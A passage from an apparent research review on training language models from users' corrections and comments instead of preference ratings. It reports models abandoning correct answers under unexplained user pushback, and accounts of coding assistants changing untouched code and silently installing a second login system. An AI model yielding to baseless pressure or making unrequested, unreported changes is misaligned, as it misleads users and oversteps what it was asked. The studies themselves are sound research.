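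DeepSeek was the best at correcting its wrong answers and the worst at keeping its right ones. On the answerable problems it started with 95% right, so changing its answers readily lost it far more right answers than it gained. On the unanswerable problems it started with only 18% right, and the same tendency raised its score to 54%. GPT-4o rarely changed its answers, so it kept its right ones and most of its wrong ones.

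Claude held firm when it had a definite answer, but gave way easily when there wasn't one. After the user suggested "36", Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of the unanswerable problems, or about 43%. This is partly excusable, because the user might know a fact that the problem leaves out, so their suggestion could carry some information. It would still have been better to ask where the 36 came from.

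The simulated user challenged every answer without giving a reason, so a challenge was no evidence that the answer was wrong. Real users presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. The simulated user also never said that the model had misread the question. The experiment shows how readily these models give in when challenged on facts, but not how they respond when a user corrects their reading of the question. A model that rightly ignores "Shouldn't it be 36?" might accept or ignore "no, I meant the wording". A good test would include both kinds of correction and reward a model for telling them apart.

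### When the user has to do the repair

In all these experiments, someone already knows what is wrong. People building software with AI often don't, because they can't read the code. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, analysed 18 public accounts, mostly from 2025, of people trying to get an AI system to produce what they wanted. Thirteen were about building software or interfaces, and eight of those described at least one of four setbacks:

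- Something the user had already got corrected went wrong again (four accounts).
- Fixing one thing repeatedly broke another (five).
- The user gave up on the project and started again (four).
- The system changed something that the user hadn't asked it to touch (three).

People chose to publish these stories and told them from memory, so we can't tell from the counts how common the setbacks are. But the stories show how much of the work can fall to the user. One professional development manager published his complete log of prompts, which includes nine messages about a selected item in a list that kept disappearing. Seven were just brief reports that it still didn't work, and only one described when the fault occurred.

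Corrections seemed to work better when they included a condition that the result could clearly meet or fail. The founder of a design software company sent six written prompts without getting the interface he wanted, then attached a sketch of the layout and got a satisfactory version within two more attempts. Another user asked for a test that would confirm the fix. By contrast, a user with no coding knowledge kept pasting in error messages, which showed that something had failed but not what a correct result would look like. A manager who writes "bring back every section and keep it under 18 pages" gives the assistant more useful information than one who writes "still wrong".

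But users can only set such a condition if they understand the problem. When friends reviewed that user's code, one suggested more descriptive names, and the user successfully passed this on to the system. Another comment was about where the code defined the page's styling, but she couldn't tell what it referred to, so she couldn't turn it into an instruction.

Two users said their corrections had disappeared because the system rewrote the code. Sato tested whether rewriting alone was enough to cause this. He told Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of cents, then made a different request and checked whether they still followed the rule. They did in all 23 trials that he could judge, including eight in which he had asked them to reorganise the program. But each program was a single short file and the rule was only two messages old, while the people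 in the accounts were working on projects with many files, over much longer conversations.

One of them had lost this same rule about money. He understood little of the code but noticed the problem when fractions of a cent appeared in the app. Another user, who had never programmed before, asked the system to add an email service, and it also installed a second login system without telling her. She couldn't see this in the code, so she didn't know there was anything to correct until the two logins conflicted, and she ended up rebuilding the project from scratch.

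## Can corrections and comments replace ratings in training?

The manager's "no, I meant the wording" can fix one draft, but it won't help the next manager who sends the same request unless a developer trains the model on it. Corrections and comments look like promising training data because they contain information that preference labels leave out.

| Feedback | Locates the fault | Gives the reason | Comes from the person who asked |
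|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two drafts | No | No | Usually not |
| Faults marked in the text | Yes | Partly, by naming the type of fault | Usually not |
| Written comment from an annotator | Often | Yes | Usually not |
| Correction during a conversation | Often | Often | Yes |

### Marking the fault

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers mark faults in a model's answers to factual questions. The model wrote each answer from a few supplied passages. Workers highlighted anything irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any claim that was wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted missing information. The same group also compared pairs of answers in the usual way. Each task took about six minutes per question.

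The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each type of fault. One scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, another checked the facts sentence by sentence, and the third scored the completeness of the whole answer. During reinforcement learning, the penalty for a false sentence came at the end of that sentence. An ordinary reward model gives one score at the end of the answer, so it is unclear which of roughly a hundred words caused that score.

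On 200 test questions, workers judged this model's answer more complete than the preference-trained model's in 39 cases and less complete in 19. This model also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant material. But when workers judged overall quality, they preferred its answer in 61 cases and the other model's in 49, with 90 ties. Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that locating the fault helps. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity scorer to judge either the finished text or the text after every sentence. For each prompt, they recorded the worst score among four samples. The average worst score was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with scores for the finished text, and 0.081 after training with scores after every sentence.

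Somebody has to choose the types of fault in advance and decide how much each one matters. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 words or word pieces, because the model copied large parts of the passages. The developer's weights therefore affect answer length, which the manager asking for a shorter report would want to decide.

Workers also don't learn by marking faults what the person asking meant. The questions came from a dataset of ambiguous questions, and workers judged completeness against the passages rather than against what a particular person needed to know.

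### Writing down the reason

A comment can describe a fault that a rating form doesn't ask about. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to describe the most important fault in a model's summary of a Reddit post. The model used the comment to write five new versions, then judged which one followed it best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen version from the post, so that it would write better summaries without needing a comment.

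With up to 5,000 examples, training with comments worked at least as well as training on summaries the annotators wrote themselves. Combining comments with comparisons worked better than using either alone. Scheurer and colleagues had the comment-trained model write 64 summaries of each post, then used a reward model trained on comparisons to pick one. Evaluators preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one about 51% of the time.

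The model was fairly weak at judging its own rewrites. Its choice beat a randomly chosen rewrite 56% of the time, while the longest rewrite did so 65% of the time. Evaluators may therefore have been rewarding length as well as the changes the comments asked for.

The annotators commented on summaries they hadn't requested, so they could explain their own judgement but not what the requester had wanted. Only the requester can supply a correction like the manager's.

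### From a log to a training update

Users already write many such corrections. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with 25 language models, and found feedback in 77 (about 35%). The 101 pieces of feedback included 37 repeated or reworded requests, 31 complaints that the model was wrong, 24 requests for missing detail, and only nine expressions of approval.

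Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such messages into training updates without asking anybody to label them. Applied to the manager's report, their method works like this:

1. The developer takes three things from the log: the manager's request, the draft with three sections missing, and the reply "no, I meant the wording".
2. The model reads the request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of that draft.
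3. It repeats the calculation for the same words, but this time the prompt also includes the manager's reply as a hint.
4. For each word, the developer subtracts the logarithm of the first probability from the logarithm of the second.
5. Training makes a word more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The model must now respond to the request without the hint.

Suppose the draft begins "I have cut the background section", and the hint lowers the probability of "cut" from 40% to 4%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.1, and its natural logarithm is about −2.3, so training discourages that word. If the hint doesn't change the probability of "section", the result is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

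Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model learns from its own behaviour in hindsight. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method then discourages the extra words. In the small set of examples the researchers show, the training signal stays close to zero when the user's next message is about something else, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email.

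Other methods have a model write a better response. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes one prompt for turning related follow-ups into rules about what to do, and another for revising the first response to follow those rules. If the user only expresses satisfaction, the list of rules can stay empty.

These methods depend on the model understanding the correction, which it may not. They also mostly teach the model to guess better rather than to ask what the user meant. A model that has read "no, I meant the wording" has no reason to ask what "shorter" means, so its response after the correction is a poor example of how to handle an ambiguous request without one.

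### How much do logs improve a model?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues first trained models on about 8,400 responses that users had praised. Human evaluators preferred the trained version of Mistral 7B to the original 77% of the time, but the original had no chat training, so it was easy to beat. With GPT-4 as the judge, training on praised responses gave a 78% win rate, compared with 75% for the same number of randomly chosen responses. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to chat. Adding responses that users had complained about raised the win rate by another percentage point.

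The extracted feedback also contained many errors. In the conversations the researchers had read themselves, their automatic method flagged 134 pieces of feedback, and 58 were correct. The researchers consider many of the others debatable.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. This raised the model's scores on five tests by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When they used randomly selected WildChat conversations instead, three scores rose by up to 1.4 points and two fell slightly. The responses in the logs came from older OpenAI models, so Qwen was partly learning from mistakes it might not have made itself.

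Their tests of Olmo 3 allow a rough comparison with preference training, though they didn't train a model on preference labels themselves. They trained two versions of Olmo 3 on logs, one saved before preference training and one saved after it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to single requests, the earlier version initially won 34.3% of the time and the later one 50.4%. Training on logs raised these figures to 35.2% and 51.8%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two kinds of training used different data, but in these tests the logs added a little to preference training and were far from replacing it.

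*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the project that had selected those conversations, provides a more direct comparison. GPT-4 found messages in which users were dissatisfied and summarised what each user wanted. A model then wrote a response to fit the summary, and this became the preferred response in a pair. In one version of the dataset, the rejected response was the one the user had complained about. In the other, the model being trained wrote both responses. Both versions were ordinary preference datasets in which each preference was based on a user's complaint.

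Shi and colleagues trained three models on these pairs and, for comparison, on UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-4 choosing the better response. Across three standard tests, training on users' complaints gave the higher score in 16 of 18 comparisons, with AlpacaEval scores adjusted for length. Most of the differences were small, typically about two points on AlpacaEval, and without the length adjustment each dataset scored higher in three of the six AlpacaEval comparisons. The complaints also came with real users' requests, which may have raised the scores on their own. Because GPT-4 chose the better responses in the comparison data, the study doesn't show that complaints work better than labels from people.

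### When the content of a complaint helps

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether using the content of a user's complaint helps more than using only the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. They then trained Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B on each set of rewrites, using logs from two sources.

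Including the complaint improved the score in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it lowered the score in all four. The largest drop, from 51.7 to 31.8, was for Mistral trained on WildChat. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. If so, training on "no, I meant the wording" could make a model respond worse to a manager who had explicitly asked for fewer sections.

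In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results from the same kind of rewrite. They trained on pairs, so the model learned to avoid the original response as well as to imitate the new one. They also gave the model a summary of each user's past preferences and used a reward model to discard poor rewrites.

The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give win rates against the original ChatGPT responses in conversations kept out of training, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The last two give scores on standard tests of single requests.

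| Training | Fit to the user | Overall | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 38.2% | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites that ignore feedback | 52.5% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use feedback | 54.6% | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Ordinary reward model | 52.7% | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model given the user's past preferences | 61.0% | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

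Rewrites that used feedback raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, while rewrites that ignored the feedback raised it by 13.8 points, so the feedback itself accounts for a little under a third of the gain. That was enough to beat the ordinary reward model by about four points in users' own conversations, but the ordinary reward model was far ahead on AlpacaEval.

In a separate comparison, removing the filtering cut the gain from feedback on the users' conversations from 23.4 points to 2.5. The method used a reward model to choose which corrections to learn from. Reward models normally learn from preference labels, so the method still depended on the labels it was meant to replace.

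### Users who leave instead of correcting

For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when an assistant goes wrong. Many repeat or reword the request. Others start a new conversation, try another assistant, or accept a poor answer and fix it themselves. One explained, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting." Some of the less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

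Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the assistant loses track of the goal, so the user has to explain it again or give up.
- **Verifiability:** checking an answer takes work, and a user in a hurry may not notice what is wrong.
- **Communication:** people know that something is off but can't put it into words, and the assistant rarely asks.
- **Informativeness:** users write "improve the flow" when the assistant needs to know which part doesn't flow and why.

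These are partly failures of grounding. The manager would explain further if a colleague looked puzzled, but several participants said they couldn't tell whether an assistant had understood them. When people doubt that a correction will work, it makes sense for them to save time by keeping it short or not giving one.

Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, which adds six aids aimed at these barriers, and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids, though the experiment didn't test whether training on that feedback would improve a model.

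Silence is much harder to use. If the manager says nothing after getting the draft, they may be happy with it, or they may be restoring the missing sections by hand. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify messages in WildChat, and only 1.25% expressed approval, compared with 26.5% that refined a request or commented on the answer. A developer who treated silence as approval would count everyone who gave up as satisfied. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method avoids that mistake by learning nothing from the last response in a conversation, but this means it also learns nothing from final responses that satisfied the user.

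Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised responses were slightly more toxic than average, and that users often praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request. A developer who rewarded every "great, thanks" would reward some of the responses that safety training is meant to prevent.

Shi and colleagues therefore told the models that wrote the preferred responses to keep those responses safe, and filtered some conversations automatically, but they acknowledge that this isn't foolproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that their method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model. Honest mistakes are also a problem. If the manager wrongly insists that sales rose 12% and the model accepts this when it sees the hint, training could teach it the wrong figure.

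### Whose correction should change the model?

Even a sincere and correct complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36% clearly preferred concise responses, while 50% preferred expansive ones. A model that learned to shorten every response because one user said "too long" would displease more people than it helped.

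Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate corrections that everyone needs from those that only some people want. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into its separate points and compares each one with the original request:

- If no fully valid response could ignore the point, it is a "Fix", such as correcting a factual error.
- If a response could ignore it and still be valid, it is a "Spec", such as a request to explain something with a kitchen analogy.
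- If it gives no reliable guidance about the original request, it is "Null", such as a new request for a poem.

Fixes change the model's default behaviour through a version of the hindsight method. Specs train a second component, which reads each new request and the default response and decides whether to suggest a change. Null points produce no update. The paper reports strong results on two benchmarks of learning from feedback.

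By this rule, "no, I meant the wording" is a Spec, because a report with fewer sections is also a valid response to "make this report shorter". That keeps the correction from becoming the default for everyone. But the second component receives only the request and the response, and the next manager may send the same four words and want fewer sections. Sorting past corrections can't resolve this, because the new request doesn't contain the missing information, so the assistant would have to know the manager or ask.

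A developer could instead train a separate copy of the model for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with simulated users who had fixed tastes, such as a liking for short, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time, and when the simulated user's taste reversed, the model soon adjusted. But the same language model played the user and judged the results, and it presumably expressed its tastes more consistently than a busy manager would.

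### What ratings still do better

Developers who collect ratings choose who answers which question, so they can show the same two drafts to every annotator, including those who would have said nothing in a conversation. Users decide for themselves when to offer corrections, and they mostly do so when they are unhappy. Shi and colleagues list this as a bias in their own dataset.

Corrections can misrepresent what most users want when satisfied users say nothing. Suppose 60 of 100 managers want sections cut, 40 want tighter wording, and the model always cuts sections. The 60 say nothing, and half of the other 40 correct the model, so the log contains 20 corrections, all asking for tighter wording. If the developer had asked all 100 managers to choose between the two kinds of draft, 60 would have chosen the one with sections cut.

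Training on those 20 corrections would push the model towards the less popular option. As it tightened the wording more often, managers who wanted cuts would start to complain too. If half of all dissatisfied managers complain and every complaint has an equal effect on the model, the two kinds of complaint balance when the model cuts sections 60% of the time. It would then satisfy 60% of the managers who want cuts and 40% of the others, or 52% overall, compared with 60% if it always cut sections.

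With uniform comparisons, a developer can also ask several people to judge the same pair of responses and measure how much they disagree, and can test a new model on the same questions as the old one. A logged correction concerns one response to one person, and other people may never see that exchange. This is probably why even the studies of corrections use comparisons to check whether their methods worked.

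The last row of Jin and colleagues' table suggests a way to use both. A reward model scored new responses using a description of what each user liked, drawn from that user's conversations. Compared with the ordinary reward model, this improved the fit to the user by 8.3 points and barely changed scores on the standard tests.
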